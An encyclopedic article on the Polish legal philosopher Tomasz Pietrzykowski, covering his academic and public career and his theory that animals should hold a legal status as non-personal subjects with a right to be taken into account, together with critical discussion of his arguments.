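# Tomasz Pietrzykowski, legal philosopher at the University of Silesia: career and work

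## Education, public office and university career since 1998

Tomasz Pietrzykowski is a Polish legal philosopher and a professor of law at the University of Silesia in Katowice. He writes on legal theory, bioethics, animal law and legal personhood, the question of which beings and organisations can hold rights and duties of their own. Most legal systems sort everything into persons and things. He is best known for proposing a status between the two, the non-personal subject of law, which is relevant mainly to animals. A being with that status would have a single right, the right to be taken into account, which would require anyone making a decision that substantially affects it to weigh its vital interests. Pietrzykowski has also governed a province, practised law, helped to run his university and sat on committees that review experiments on animals and people.

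### From law student to vice-rector

Pietrzykowski graduated in law from the University of Silesia in 1998 and has spent his academic career there. The main dates of his early career come from *Tomasz Pietrzykowski*, a profile by SPCG, the law firm that listed him as of counsel (an affiliated lawyer who is not a partner) in its Katowice office. He received his doctorate in law in 2003 and joined the faculty the same year. In 2004 he became a legal counsel (*radca prawny*), which is one of Poland's two main professions for practising lawyers, alongside advocate. At the firm he practised constitutional, administrative and civil law, which are more conventional subjects than those he later became known for.

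From 2005 to 2007 he was voivode of Silesia, the central government's representative in the Polish province. The prime minister appoints the voivode, who heads the government's administration in the province, coordinates the response to emergencies and checks that the acts of local councils are lawful. The post is separate from the province's elected government. Pietrzykowski took office two years after his doctorate and one year after he qualified as a legal counsel.

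He then returned to his academic career. In 2012 he obtained his habilitation, the Polish degree above the doctorate, which scholars earn through substantial research after the doctorate. SPCG describes him at this stage as an associate professor in the university's department of theory and philosophy of law.

In Poland, "professor" can mean either a university post or a title that the president confers for life, and Pietrzykowski has both. The state gazette, Monitor Polski, listed him in 2021 among the new holders of the title, under the social sciences, in the discipline of law. In February 2024 the university still called him an associate professor in English. His faculty announced in February 2022 that he had won an award from the Minister of Education and Science (*Prof. dr hab. Tomasz Pietrzykowski laureatem Nagrody Ministra Edukacji i Nauki*, 2022).

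His longest-running office is that of vice-rector, or deputy head of the university, for international and domestic cooperation. Global Animal Law's profile *Tomasz Pietrzykowski* dates the start to 2016. He has served under two rectors, Andrzej Kowalczyk until 2020 and Ryszard Koziołek since then. The University of Silesia (2024) again named him among the vice-rectors for the 2024–2028 term, which began on 1 September 2024. He was still in office on 25 March 2026, when the University of Silesia (2026) listed him among those who attend its senate with an advisory vote.

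In 2026 Pietrzykowski was a professor in Katowice and, at least in the spring, vice-rector. *Tomasz Pietrzykowski*, a profile published by the Italian science festival Trieste Next for a talk on animal minds and the law, lists the vice-rectorship among the positions he "has held". The profile is undated but seems to be later, and the phrase could refer to a current or a past post, so it doesn't establish that he has stepped down.

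### Ethics committees, national councils and a law clinic

Several of his other roles are directly relevant to his writing, most closely his work on the National Ethics Committee for Animal Experimentation. Polish scientists who want to experiment on animals need the consent of a local ethics committee, and the national committee, attached to the ministry responsible for science, hears appeals from local decisions. Much of the work involves weighing the animals' suffering against the knowledge an experiment may yield. Under the right he proposes, many other decision-makers would have to do something similar.

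The dates of his service have to come from profiles written years apart:

- SPCG describes him as deputy chair. The firm lists his habilitation of 2012 but not the vice-rectorship of 2016, so its profile probably dates from the years between.
- Global Animal Law, writing in 2016 or later, calls him a member and former deputy chair.
- By 22 February 2023 he was chair, according to University of Silesia Press (2023).

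Pietrzykowski has also served on medical bioethics committees. In Poland, a medical experiment on human subjects needs a favourable opinion from such a committee, whose members include doctors and people from outside medicine, such as lawyers. When SPCG wrote its profile of him, he was deputy chair of the committee at the Medical University of Silesia. By February 2023 he had left that committee and was deputy chair of the one at the Silesian Medical Chamber, the self-governing body of the region's doctors.

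Global Animal Law also credits him with supervising a student law clinic that advises on animal law, the only one in Poland at the time. The clinic helps non-governmental organisations and anyone else seeking legal means of defending animals.

Pietrzykowski's work as vice-rector led to another group of posts. On 21 May 2020 he became chair of the council of the National Agency for Academic Exchange (NAWA, by its Polish initials), as the representative of the minister in charge of higher education. Poland set up the agency in 2017 to support international research cooperation, fund exchanges, and promote Polish higher education and the Polish language abroad. The council is one of the agency's two governing bodies and has an advisory role. According to the university's *Prof. Tomasz Pietrzykowski Appointed Chairman of the Board in NAWA* (2020), it proposes directions for the agency, gives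 opinions on its activity reports and periodically assesses its progress on its plans. Other seats belong to the prime minister, several ministries, the rectors' conference, and national bodies of students and doctoral candidates.

Council terms last four years, but he needed reappointment after eighteen months, presumably because he had joined partway through the first term. The new council began work on 9 November 2021, and his second term was to last until 2025, according to the notice *Prof. Tomasz Pietrzykowski appointed for the next term* (2021). On 31 January 2024 he also joined a team of experts that NAWA and the ministry had convened to draft a national strategy for internationalising higher education and science. The university described three sub-teams in *Prof. Tomasz Pietrzykowski becomes a member of the Expert Team* (2024), one each for students and teaching, researchers and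 their mobility, and science diplomacy.

According to University of Silesia Press, as of February 2023 Pietrzykowski also headed the university's Research Centre for Public Policy and Regulatory Governance. He presided over the Katowice chamber of commerce's arbitration court, which settles business disputes privately when the parties agree to use it. He had earlier sat on the chamber's advisory council, and had been a member of the ethics committee of the legal counsels' national council since 2010.

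### Persons and things: the background to his work

Most of the work Pietrzykowski is known for concerns the legal concept of the person. Pietrzykowski and Stancioli (2016) trace the concept's history in their introduction to *New Approaches to the Personhood in Law*, a volume of nine essays. Brunello Stancioli, the co-editor, is a law professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil.

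In ordinary speech a person is a human being, but in law a person is anyone or anything that can be a party to legal relations, and so can own, owe, sue and be sued. Lawyers today recognise two kinds. Natural persons are human beings, from birth until death. Juristic persons are organisations such as companies, states, municipalities and churches. Everything else counts as a thing, with a few exceptions that fit the word badly, such as energy, water and air. Things have no rights, and persons have rights over them. A cow is therefore a thing in law, like a cart, even where a statute forbids cruelty to cows.

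Pietrzykowski and Stancioli trace the division back at least to the Roman jurists. The best-known Roman textbook, the *Institutes* of Gaius from the second century, arranges private law under persons, things and actions (lawsuits). The division also matches a contrast people draw well beyond law, between a subject who acts and an object that is acted upon, which helps explain why the legal scheme seems so natural to people who have never studied law.

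Who counts as a person in law has changed a great deal. For most of its history, the category excluded some human beings. Pietrzykowski and Stancioli list many groups that one legal system or another shut out: slaves, captives, women, non-citizens, and newborn children whom the father had not yet accepted. Convicts could lose their personhood through "civil death", a penalty that ended their legal existence while they were still alive. Rome could declare someone an enemy of the Roman people, with similar effect.

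The list combines rather different conditions. A Roman slave was someone else's property, while a free Roman woman whose father had died could own property but needed a guardian's approval for certain transactions. These differences do not weaken the main point and arguably support it, since they show that legal standing has come in degrees before. The rule that every human being is a natural person is fairly recent, and Pietrzykowski and Stancioli remark that in some places the commitment to it is only declaratory.

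Organisations became legal persons in a different way. The idea that a body of people could be a person separate from its members emerged in late Roman law, and medieval canonists, the lawyers of the Church, did most to develop it. A religious order had to hold land and take on obligations that did not belong to any particular monk and did not lapse when he died, so the canonists treated the order itself as the holder. Merchants and industrialists later found the same device extremely useful, and it became one of the main legal supports of the market economy.

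Nineteenth-century jurists argued about what a legal person, such as a company, really is. Some held that it is a pure fiction, a convenient way of speaking. Others held that it rests on something real, but disagreed about whether that was the group of people, their common will, or the property set aside for their purpose. Lawyers now argue mostly about which rights an organisation should have. Pietrzykowski and Stancioli cite the *Hobby Lobby* case of 2014, in which the United States Supreme Court sided with a family-owned company that objected on religious grounds to paying for some forms of contraception. The Court relied on a statute, the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, and left the constitutional question undecided, although Pietrzykowski and Stancioli present the case as a ruling on constitutionally protected freedom of conscience. The case still serves their purpose, because the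 judges accepted that, in law, a company can exercise religion.

Pietrzykowski and Stancioli conclude from this history that nobody should assume the present boundary is final. They suggest that people in each age are tempted to see their own convictions as the truth that remains once past errors are gone, and they call it "utterly naïve" to expect the concept of a person to stay fixed for the next fifty or two hundred years.

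This is a convincing argument against complacency, but it is less helpful in deciding where to draw the line next. Lawmakers who freed slaves or gave married women control of their property were admitting human beings to a status that other human beings already had, so someone who thinks humanity is the right criterion can welcome all of those reforms and stop there. Companies are a more awkward precedent for that person because they are not human, but people create them and run them for human ends. Neither precedent quite fits an animal, which has interests of its own and cannot take on duties.

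Pietrzykowski and Stancioli therefore rest much of their case on developments outside the law. Biologists have found evidence of complex feeling and thought in many animals. Claims on behalf of chimpanzees and dolphins, once made only by a few radical philosophers, now reach parliaments and courts. Scientists have also produced animals that carry human genes or tissue, including populations of human nerve cells. The rule that every human being is a person assumes that one can always tell whether an organism is human, but there may be no answer for one that thoroughly mixes human and animal material.

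## Legal theory and its relation to science

Pietrzykowski defends a form of legal naturalism, the view that legal theory should fit, and draw on, what scientists find out about minds and behaviour. He thinks lawyers have some reason to take account of science. Without such a reason, findings about animal minds and mixed organisms would not affect the legal concept of a person.

Naturalists in legal philosophy disagree about what naturalism requires. In an encyclopedia entry discussed in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the philosopher Luka Burazin distinguishes substantive from methodological naturalism. One substantive version holds that only what the empirical sciences can identify is real, which leaves it unclear what a right or a duty could be. Methodological naturalists ask only that philosophers use scientific methods or results. Pietrzykowski mostly argues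 for methodological naturalism, although his distrust of human dignity as a "metaphysical" idea partly reflects the stricter substantive view.

### Legal intuition and the limits of naturalism

Two of his books on general theory, *Etyczne problemy prawa* (*The Ethical Problems in Law*, 2011) and *Ujarzmianie Lewiatana* (*Taming the Leviathan*, 2014), concern law and political morality. The second is a set of essays on the rule of law, the principle that those who govern must obey the law. Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state. Pietrzykowski returned to the proper use of state power in *Foundations of Animal Law* (2023). Following the American philosopher John Rawls, he holds there that lawmakers owe equal respect to citizens with different ideas of a good life, and that neither Catholic nor atheist legislators should write their own creed into law.

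Pietrzykowski brought psychology into his legal theory with *Intuicja prawnicza* (*Legal Intuition*, 2012), subtitled "towards external integration of legal theory". Polish jurists had argued about integration since the 1960s. They called it internal when it combined work within one discipline and external when it combined work from different disciplines. For a theorist of legal reasoning, external integration means that an account of how lawyers think has to agree with what psychologists know about how people think.

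Many psychologists divide thinking into fast, automatic processes, driven by association and emotion, and slow, deliberate analysis. Pietrzykowski adopts this division and holds that slow thinking rests on fast thinking, whose significance for lawyers is the subject of the 2012 book. If judges rely heavily on fast thinking, they may sense the right outcome first and look for the legal argument afterwards, whereas on a textbook account they find the applicable rule, establish the facts and deduce the result. The written judgment would then be a poor record of how the judge reached the decision, though it could still be a good test of whether the law supports it.

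Research on judges gives reasons both to distrust such intuitions and to rely on them. Zygmunt (2017), in *Intuicja sędziowska*, discusses experiments in which legally irrelevant factors swayed judges' decisions. In a well-known 2006 experiment, the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German lawyers roll a pair of loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a nine proposed longer sentences than those who rolled a three. Zygmunt also describes research that treats a judge's intuition more favourably, as a skill like a chess master's sense of a position. According to *Expert Intuition in Legal Domain* (2022), lawyers can plausibly have this skill in most cases. It fails when the question is entirely new, because they have had no regularities to learn from, and when legal and moral intuitions conflict.

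Whether a chimpanzee can be a legal person seems to be a hard case of both kinds, so a lawyer's strong sense that it obviously cannot is rather weak evidence. Zygmunt (2020) argues more generally that models of legal reasoning that leave out intuition cannot explain how lawyers solve hard cases, and suspects that theorists built these models to suit their own assumptions about law. External integration is meant to correct this fault.

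Psychology can explain why a judge reached a decision, but it can't show that the decision was legally correct. Pietrzykowski addresses this limit in *Naturalism and the Frontiers of Legal Science* (2021) by separating "legal science" from "the science of law". Legal science is the traditional work of interpreting legal texts. He thinks it has to remain hermeneutic, concerned with what texts mean rather than with causes. The science of law treats law as a set of causally connected facts, and economists, evolutionary biologists and behavioural researchers can all contribute to it. Its standing as a science depends on whether its explanations connect to those of other disciplines.

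If a statute forbids causing animals "unnecessary" suffering, a commentator who asks what "unnecessary" covers is doing legal science. Brain scans would not answer that question. A researcher who asks why prosecutors rarely bring charges under the statute is doing the science of law, and could use statistics, interviews or experiments.

The 2021 book continues the 2012 programme but limits it. External integration belongs naturally in the science of law, while the interpretation of statutes keeps its own method. The two are harder to separate in practice, since a commentator on "unnecessary" suffering needs to know which animals suffer and from what. Pietrzykowski also gives the philosophy of law its own task of finding the factual and moral beliefs that lawmakers take for granted and comparing them with current knowledge. He attempts this in his argument about personhood.

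### The picture of the world behind legal rules

The argument starts from presuppositions, the assumptions a statement needs to make sense. "The sun has set" and "the sun has not set" both presuppose that there is a sun and that it sets. Pietrzykowski applies the idea in *Foundations of Animal Law* to a rule that whoever kills a human being shall go to prison. The rule presupposes that human beings exist, that they are mortal and that other people can kill them. It also presupposes that offenders value their freedom, since prison would otherwise be no punishment, and, more controversially, that people have free will. Other assumptions concern value, such as the worth of a human life compared with an offender's liberty. Some mix fact and value, such as an assumption about when a human life begins.

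Together these assumptions make up the picture of the world on which a legal order rests. People living under it rarely notice this picture because it seems obvious to them. It is easier to see from a distance. Pietrzykowski's examples include the Babylonian law that required a wife suspected of adultery to jump into the river, and the duty of a Trobriand widow to wear her late husband's jawbone around her neck. He expects later generations to find some of today's laws just as strange.

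Pietrzykowski thinks the most likely candidates are the laws that distinguish people from animals. For most animal experiments, the law requires that the expected knowledge or practical benefit justify the procedure. For experiments on people, it requires the subject's willing consent, however great the benefit. Legislators seldom explain the difference because they assume human beings have a special value.

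Pietrzykowski calls this assumption juridical humanism. He takes the word "humanism" from Józef Bocheński, a Polish logician and Dominican friar who included it in a short dictionary of a hundred philosophical superstitions. Humanists in Bocheński's sense believe that human beings are superior to all other creatures and differ from them in kind, not just in degree. They often also believe that human beings live in nature without belonging to it. Humanism in this sense has little to do with classical learning or kindness.

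Polish law offers plenty of evidence for the diagnosis. The constitution names inherent human dignity as the source of all rights and freedoms. In a 1997 judgment on abortion, the Constitutional Tribunal held that only people can be true subjects of rights and duties in a democratic state. The colonnade of the Supreme Court in Warsaw bears a maxim from the Roman jurist Hermogenianus that all law exists for the sake of human beings. Pietrzykowski does not see companies as an exception, since they too serve human ends.

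Pietrzykowski then turns to the conflict with science. Human beings evolved as other animals did, and the brain structures that produce pain and basic emotions are much older than our species. He considers vertebrates, and very probably octopuses and their relatives, to be sentient, meaning that they can have experiences that feel good or bad to them. Researchers have also found planning, tool use, simple symbols and rudimentary culture in some nonhuman species. Alex, a grey parrot that the psychologist Irene Pepperberg studied for thirty years, used more than a hundred words correctly and could solve simple arithmetic problems.

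Pietrzykowski concludes that this kinship "directly falsifies" the central dogmas of humanism, which is too strong. Evolution refutes the belief that human beings stand outside nature. The evidence also weakens the belief that humans differ in kind from other animals, but small differences can add up to a large one, and Pietrzykowski himself accepts that human language, technology and abstract thought are unique. The belief that human beings are worth more than other animals is a value judgement that no experiment could falsify, though biologists can undermine some of the reasons people give for it.

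In *Ludzkie, niezbyt ludzkie* (2016), a title that plays on Nietzsche's *Human, All Too Human*, Pietrzykowski calls for a revision of the legal understanding of personhood. He thinks it is in a crisis of the kind described by Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the shared framework within which researchers choose problems and judge solutions. Observations that do not fit the paradigm are anomalies, and enough serious ones produce a crisis, although scientists give up a paradigm only once they have another to replace it. For legal personhood, the anomalies come from outside law, from biology, neuroscience, and work on human-animal organisms and artificial intelligence, and no replacement is ready. Pietrzykowski calls his essay a very preliminary outline.

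The comparison explains why lawyers might keep a category long after its justification has weakened, but it is less useful for proving that they must abandon the category. A physical theory fails in its main purpose if it cannot account for the observations. The rule that all human beings and only they are natural persons is meant to settle who holds which rights, not to make predictions. A legislature could know everything about animal minds and still keep the rule for reasons of convenience or human solidarity.

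### How much modest naturalisation concedes

Pietrzykowski accepts a good part of this. In *Towards modest naturalization of personhood in law* (2017) he grants that who counts as a person in law is "to a large extent conventional". In *Foundations of Animal Law* he draws on the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen to argue that even a human being becomes a legal person only through a decision of the lawmaker, who settles when the status begins and what follows from it. No discovery about an animal's brain can therefore make it a legal person. But Pietrzykowski holds that lawmakers' conventions rest on beliefs about the world, which may be false. He prefers modest naturalisation to more extreme versions because it leaves room for ethical and practical concerns as well as for science.

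In an earlier article, *Problem podmiotowości prawnej zwierząt z perspektywy filozofii prawa* (2015), Pietrzykowski objects to a position that a thoroughgoing naturalist might take, which is to ignore species and assign legal status by each individual's mental abilities. He argues that officials could not apply this test reliably, because such abilities vary by degree, and that it could deprive people of equal status if age, illness or disability limits their abilities. He regards the equality of all human beings before the law as one of the most valuable achievements of modern legal culture. He would treat any proposal that endangers it with the greatest caution, especially one based on scientific claims, which are always provisional.

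He therefore bases legal status on what is typical of a species. Human beings typically combine sentience with complex reasoning, which justifies treating every human being as a person, including those who lack some of the typical abilities. Hares, ravens and elephants are typically sentient, so he would give them some legal standing as non-personal subjects of law. On this view, human dignity is a name for the typical biological endowment of the human species.

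Treating an individual according to what is normal for its kind protects human equality, but the biological facts do not require a judge to do so. Pietrzykowski chooses this rule largely because the alternative would be dangerous for vulnerable people, which is a good reason, but a moral and practical one. He later became warier of reinterpreting dignity. In *Against Dignity* (2021), he warns that tying dignity to biological qualities could work against people with limited abilities, and he prefers to base animal law on sentience and leave the foundations of human equality unchanged.

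Other naturalists doubt that a moderate position is stable. In *On the naturalisation of law* (2017), Bartosz Brożek, a legal philosopher in Kraków, criticises keeping law and science separate, naturalising law radically and naturalising it moderately. He proposes instead that naturalisation comes in degrees, according to how well legal and scientific thinking cohere. Pietrzykowski could accept much of this, since his complaint about juridical humanism is that it coheres badly with biology. But a legislator can't determine from a measure of coherence how much incoherence to tolerate for the sake of human equality.

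### From facts about animals to legal duties

The main objection to the argument goes back to David Hume, who observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morals slip from what is the case to what ought to be. The fact that a pig feels pain implies nothing about what the law should do unless one adds that its pain matters. States already favour their own citizens over foreigners without supposing that foreigners feel less. Similarly, someone could accept everything Pietrzykowski reports about animals and still want the law to serve human beings first.

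In the introduction to *Naturalism and the Frontiers of Legal Science*, Pietrzykowski recounts an extreme separation of facts from values: Ludwig Wittgenstein's early view that only statements of fact make sense and ethics cannot be put into words. A naturalist who accepted that view could describe the law's treatment of animals but could not meaningfully criticise it.

He takes up the problem in the epilogue of *Foundations of Animal Law*, which discusses two fallacies. The naturalistic fallacy, in the usual sense of the term, is inferring that something is right because it is natural. The moralistic fallacy is the reverse, inferring that something is true because it would be good if it were. A person would commit it by dismissing evidence that fish feel pain because fishing would otherwise look cruel.

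He replies that science has a limited but real role in ethics. Moral judgements often depend on factual beliefs, and moral progress consists partly in giving up judgements that depend on false beliefs. If people deny animals protection because they believe, as Descartes did, that animals are machines without feeling, evidence that animals feel removes their reason. Pietrzykowski also avoids treating nature as a guide to conduct. Following the legal philosopher Wojciech Załuski, he argues that evolution left human beings with a "tribal" morality that favours the group and distrusts outsiders. Ethical reformers since Buddha and Socrates have worked largely against those inclinations, extending concern to people outside the group and eventually to animals.

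In the 2015 article, Pietrzykowski adds that the mere existence of an interest puts no one under a duty to satisfy it. He says humans have duties towards animals because humans are capable of having duties and have taken direct control of many animals' lives for their own purposes. This relies on the plausible moral principle that power over another creature's welfare carries responsibility for it. The principle supplies much of what is needed to get from the fact of suffering to the claim that people should do something about it.

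These replies answer the charge that he derives the law directly from biology, but they are less effective against an opponent who has the facts right and still puts human beings first. Pietrzykowski defines ethical progress as the growing power of moral beliefs to reduce suffering in every being that can suffer. A legal order that gives animals more weight therefore counts as progress by definition, and the opponent would reject the definition. Pietrzykowski also writes that the only remaining defences of the existing order are mental conservatism and convenience, but his own worry about human equality is a more respectable motive for keeping at least part of it.

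His liberalism raises the same difficulty in practice. If lawmakers should not impose a private creed, a farmer or hunter may ask why they should impose the view that animals count for their own sake. Pietrzykowski answers that toleration ends where people harm others without justification, and that "others" should now include every creature able to suffer. But the farmer can accept the rule about harm and still deny that "others" includes animals. Liberal neutrality cannot settle that dispute, because the rule applies only once someone has decided whom it protects.

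## Animal law and the right to be taken into account

In the preface to *Foundations of Animal Law*, published in Polish in 2022 and in English in 2023, Pietrzykowski recalls organising local protests against animal abuse as a teenager. He would not have believed then that he would see a new branch of law emerge. He also credits the zoologist Andrzej Elżanowski, an academic advocate of animal rights, with inspiring the idea of the non-personal subject of law and helping him develop it.

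### From limited rights to a single right

In *Animals as Non-personal Carriers of Legal Rights*, published in a Polish law journal, Elżanowski and Pietrzykowski (2013) argued that the law can no longer divide the world into persons and commodities, given what scientists know about the minds of vertebrates. Most vertebrates have experiences that matter to them but are not aware of themselves as agents. The article proposed legal rights suited to such animals, even if very limited compared with human rights. It also suggested that the law might treat great apes as persons, with some limitations.

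Pietrzykowski gave the proposal a basis in the theory of rights in "Beyond Personhood", a paper that the blog post *Species Rights* (2015) quotes at length. Legal philosophers have long disagreed about what a right is. According to the interest theory, I have a right if someone else's duty protects some part of my well-being. According to the will theory, a right gives me control over someone else's duty. A creditor, for example, can demand payment or forgive the debt. Pietrzykowski thinks both theories describe something real, so he distinguishes interest rights from choice rights.

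Pietrzykowski proposes two kinds of right-holder: sentient creatures, which can have only elementary (interest) rights, and persons, who can also have choice rights. He draws this distinction because a baby can have an interest right not to be hurt without knowing anything about rights, but a choice right is no use to the baby until someone exercises it on the baby's behalf. Animals are in much the same position, except that they never become able to exercise choice rights themselves.

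His view of the great apes has shifted. In "Beyond Personhood" he wrote that no non-human creature yet seemed to qualify as a person, but in 2023 he accepted that chimpanzees and a few other animals may have a borderline form of personhood.

In a chapter published in 2017, Pietrzykowski reduced the elementary rights to one, the right to be taken into account. A right not to be caged would prohibit people from caging an animal, but a right to be taken into account only obliges them to weigh the animal's interest in not being caged. The animal's protection therefore depends on how people weigh that interest.

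### How the weighing would work

The argument starts from the claim that sentience is enough to give a creature interests, because a sentient creature's life can go better or worse for the creature itself. Pietrzykowski distinguishes interests from wants with the example of a hungry person who wants to eat a poisonous mushroom, thinking it is edible. Similarly, a pig can have an interest in more space even if it cannot form any idea of what would be good for it.

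An interest alone puts nobody under a duty, so Pietrzykowski also needs a moral reason to respect it. He finds one in both main traditions of modern ethics. Utilitarians count all pleasure and suffering, so they have no grounds for leaving animals out. Immanuel Kant excluded animals because he thought people owe duties only to rational beings. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard revises Kant by distinguishing two ways of being an end in oneself. Rational beings make moral laws, but any creature with a good of its own can be an end that those laws require people to respect. In *Kant, Korsgaard and the Moral Status of Animals*, Pietrzykowski (2015) found her overall picture convincing but objected to her account of human and animal selves and of the relation between moral and legal rights.

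As a legal rule, the proposal would bind legislators, officials, courts, private people and companies. It would cover road building, town planning and farming. They would have to consider an animal's interests, though human interests could outweigh them, and an independent court could review the result. Authorised representatives would bring the case for the animal. The Polish Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that an animal is not the victim of the crime of animal abuse, because it is not a person. Pietrzykowski also suggests that the law might replace ownership of animals with a relation combining elements of ownership and guardianship.

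Poland's Animal Protection Act has stated since 1997 that an animal is not a thing, but it has not made animals subjects with rights of their own. Pietrzykowski considers this a temporary stage. He wants the new status written into the constitution so that it binds parliament too. In *Against Dignity* he praises a draft by the Finnish Animal Rights Law Society, which would require decision-makers to consider animals' interests and individual needs whenever a decision significantly affects the animals' living conditions. But he rejects the draft's presumption that every animal is sentient until science shows otherwise, which would cover millions of simple invertebrates that nobody has studied.

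To judge the weighing, Pietrzykowski borrows the test of proportionality, which courts already use for limits on human rights. *Against Dignity* sets three conditions for sacrificing an animal's interest to a human one:

- The human interest cannot be satisfied in any other way.
- The chosen method costs the animal as little as possible.
- The human interest is not disproportionately trivial beside the animal's.

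The answer depends largely on how one describes the human interest. Suppose a farmer keeps hens in cages. If the interest is in having enough to eat, the cages fail the first condition, since most people in rich countries could eat something else. If the interest is in very cheap eggs, the cages may pass, and the question becomes whether low prices are trivial compared with a life in a cage. Depending on how strict it is, a court could use this test to end most animal farming or leave it almost unchanged. Pietrzykowski accepts that the test guarantees no particular result and replies that legal balancing is often like this. That is true, but judges who balance human rights can rely on much wider agreement about what people are owed.

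The review of animal experiments is the closest thing to a test of the idea. Ethics committees already weigh benefit against harm, and EU law also requires that no other method will do. Pietrzykowski, who has chaired Poland's national committee, reports that Polish committees refuse only a negligible share of applications. They get most applicants to change their plans, sometimes several times, and he hopes this improves the animals' treatment. On this evidence, a duty to weigh interests seldom stops harmful practices but makes them somewhat less harmful.

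The EU directive on animal experiments also prohibits procedures that cause severe suffering that is likely to last and cannot be relieved, although governments may allow provisional exceptions. The right to be taken into account sets no limit on suffering, so in principle a large enough human benefit could justify any amount of it.

### Slaughter without stunning

The Polish dispute over religious slaughter shows what the right might change. EU law requires slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them, but it exempts religious rites and lets member states set stricter rules. Jewish law, and Islamic law as many Muslims understand it, rules out stunning before the cut. Poland's parliament removed the religious exception from the Animal Protection Act in 2002. A ministerial regulation allowed the practice to continue until 2012, when the Constitutional Tribunal held that the minister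 had no power to override the statute. On 10 December 2014 the Tribunal reversed the effect of that ruling by holding that the ban violated religious freedom. Pietrzykowski and Aleksandra Lis discussed the outcome in a 2015 article, *Animals as Objects of Ritual Slaughter*.

The Polish constitution allows parliament to restrict religious practice only for listed reasons. Animal welfare is not on the list but public morality is, so the ban's defenders had to argue that the treatment of animals is a matter of public morality. The Tribunal suggested that it was not yet one but presumably would be before long. Pietrzykowski calls this view embarrassingly ignorant. He points out that European moral philosophers have discussed the treatment of animals since Pythagoras, that large majorities in surveys want to limit animal suffering, and that the law punishes cruelty. The European Court of Human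 Rights later took a view similar to his. In February 2024 it upheld Belgian bans on slaughter without stunning and accepted that public morals can include animal welfare.

If animals had the right to be taken into account, the Tribunal could not have disposed of their interests so quickly. It would have had to apply the three conditions:

- **Is the harm unavoidable?** Some Muslim authorities accept reversible stunning, from which an animal could recover if nobody cut its throat. For their followers the harm is avoidable. Observant Jews could avoid it in Poland only by importing meat, which moves the suffering elsewhere, or by giving up meat.
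- **Is the method the least harmful one?** A court could require stunning immediately after the cut and forbid the more frightening ways of restraining cattle.
- **Is the human interest trivial?** Religious observance is not trivial. The profits of exporters are a weaker reason, although their customers abroad may be observant too.

This reasoning favours a narrow exception for religious communities in Poland. In 2020 the lower house of parliament passed a bill with roughly this exception, but it never became law. A court that gave more weight to the animals' pain could still uphold a complete ban.

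Pietrzykowski sees such disputes as conflicts between values that the law already recognises, and he objects when people dismiss a proposed ban as antisemitic. He is right that concern for animals can be sincere, but antisemitic politicians were behind a 1936 Polish law that restricted kosher slaughter, so Jewish organisations had good reason to be suspicious. Anyone weighing the human interests fairly would consider what a ban means to a small minority with that history.

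### Dignity, personhood and the alternatives

Switzerland's constitution refers to the dignity of living beings, and its Animal Welfare Act protects the dignity of animals as well as their welfare. Pietrzykowski argues in *Against Dignity* that other countries should not base their animal law on dignity.

His philosophical objection comes from the Danish jurist Alf Ross. In a 1957 article, Ross imagined a tribe that believes anyone who eats the chief's food becomes "tû-tû", and that anyone who is tû-tû must undergo purification. The word stands for nothing. The tribe could drop it and require purification of anyone who eats the chief's food. Ross thought legal terms such as "ownership" work the same way, connecting certain facts with certain consequences. Pietrzykowski says the same of dignity, which connects the fact that someone is born human with the requirement to treat them in certain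 ways.

Ross considered such words useful shorthand and did not want lawyers to give them up. He included "right" among them, so the argument applies equally to a right to be taken into account. Pietrzykowski nearly concedes this when he writes that the only point of giving animals legal rights is to make clear how strong the human duty is. His better argument is that people treat dignity as a hidden property that explains why humans matter, whereas scientists can study sentience.

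Pietrzykowski also has practical objections to dignity. He argues that it is all-or-nothing, so granting it to chimpanzees would leave the legal position of most other animals unchanged. It could also lead lawmakers to forbid harmless things. Swiss law restricts dressing up or shaving animals to make them look ridiculous, even when they don't suffer, and he regards this as a human worry projected onto animals. The all-or-nothing objection fits Swiss law poorly, however, because the Swiss Act allows overriding interests to justify a burden on an animal. The Swiss therefore already weigh dignity much as Pietrzykowski would weigh interests.

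Pietrzykowski wants the law to recognise two moral distinctions. The first is between sentient creatures, which have interests, and everything else. The second is between moral agents, who can have duties and be responsible for what they do, and those who cannot. A moral patient can be wronged even if it cannot have duties. In 2014 a New York court refused to release a chimpanzee called Tommy because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or answer for their actions. Pietrzykowski thinks this kind of reasoning confuses the two distinctions, since a baby has no duties either and the law still protects it. But he thinks calling Tommy a person would blur the line between agents and patients, so he wants a third category.

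The American lawyer Steven Wise, who founded the organisation behind Tommy's case, sought personhood for animals with enough autonomy, such as great apes. Pietrzykowski's all-or-nothing objection works against this position, because it is hard to see what pigs would gain if chimpanzees became legal persons. It doesn't work against Gary Francione, an American law professor who would make every sentient animal a person and end all animal exploitation. The Swiss legal scholar Saskia Stucki also connects personhood with rights to life, liberty, integrity and dignity that would rule out most present uses of animals.

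Pietrzykowski's main objection to Francione is about feasibility. He notes that no legislature has made animals persons and argues that the law cannot get too far ahead of public attitudes. Courts have occasionally gone further than legislatures. In 2016 an Argentinian judge ordered a zoo to send a chimpanzee called Cecilia to a sanctuary and described her as a non-human legal person.

Francione argues that human and animal interests cannot be weighed fairly while humans own animals, and the record of the ethics committees tends to support him. Pietrzykowski admits that courts and officials might play down the weaker status until it made no real difference, and he calls this the most important weakness of his approach. He accepts the risk because a flexible status could grow stronger as attitudes change.

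How far Pietrzykowski differs from Stucki is harder to judge. European courts apply proportionality to most of humans' fundamental rights too, so an animal's right to life need not be absolute. But such a right would require anyone who wanted to kill the animal to justify it. Pietrzykowski's first condition could do the same if judges took "unavoidable" literally.

### A limited preference for human beings

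Pietrzykowski thinks the law should no longer exist to serve only human interests, but that it could still favour humans over animals to some extent. He called this view "modestly specist" in the paper quoted in *Species Rights*, and later called it inclusive humanism.

The preference for humans is clearest in who counts as a person. A non-human creature would need the actual mental abilities of a person, whereas a human being would need only sentience. Pietrzykowski defends this difference by arguing that humans are fallible, so no theory should put any human being's existing status at risk. Human fallibility also made him wary of assigning status by individual ability.

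Pietrzykowski suggests that non-personal status could improve the position of certain borderline cases, including embryos and newborns with anencephaly, who lack most of the brain. It might help embryos, but a living newborn is already a legal person in most countries, so the new status would be a demotion. It would also contradict his own rule that human beings should count as persons from birth to death.

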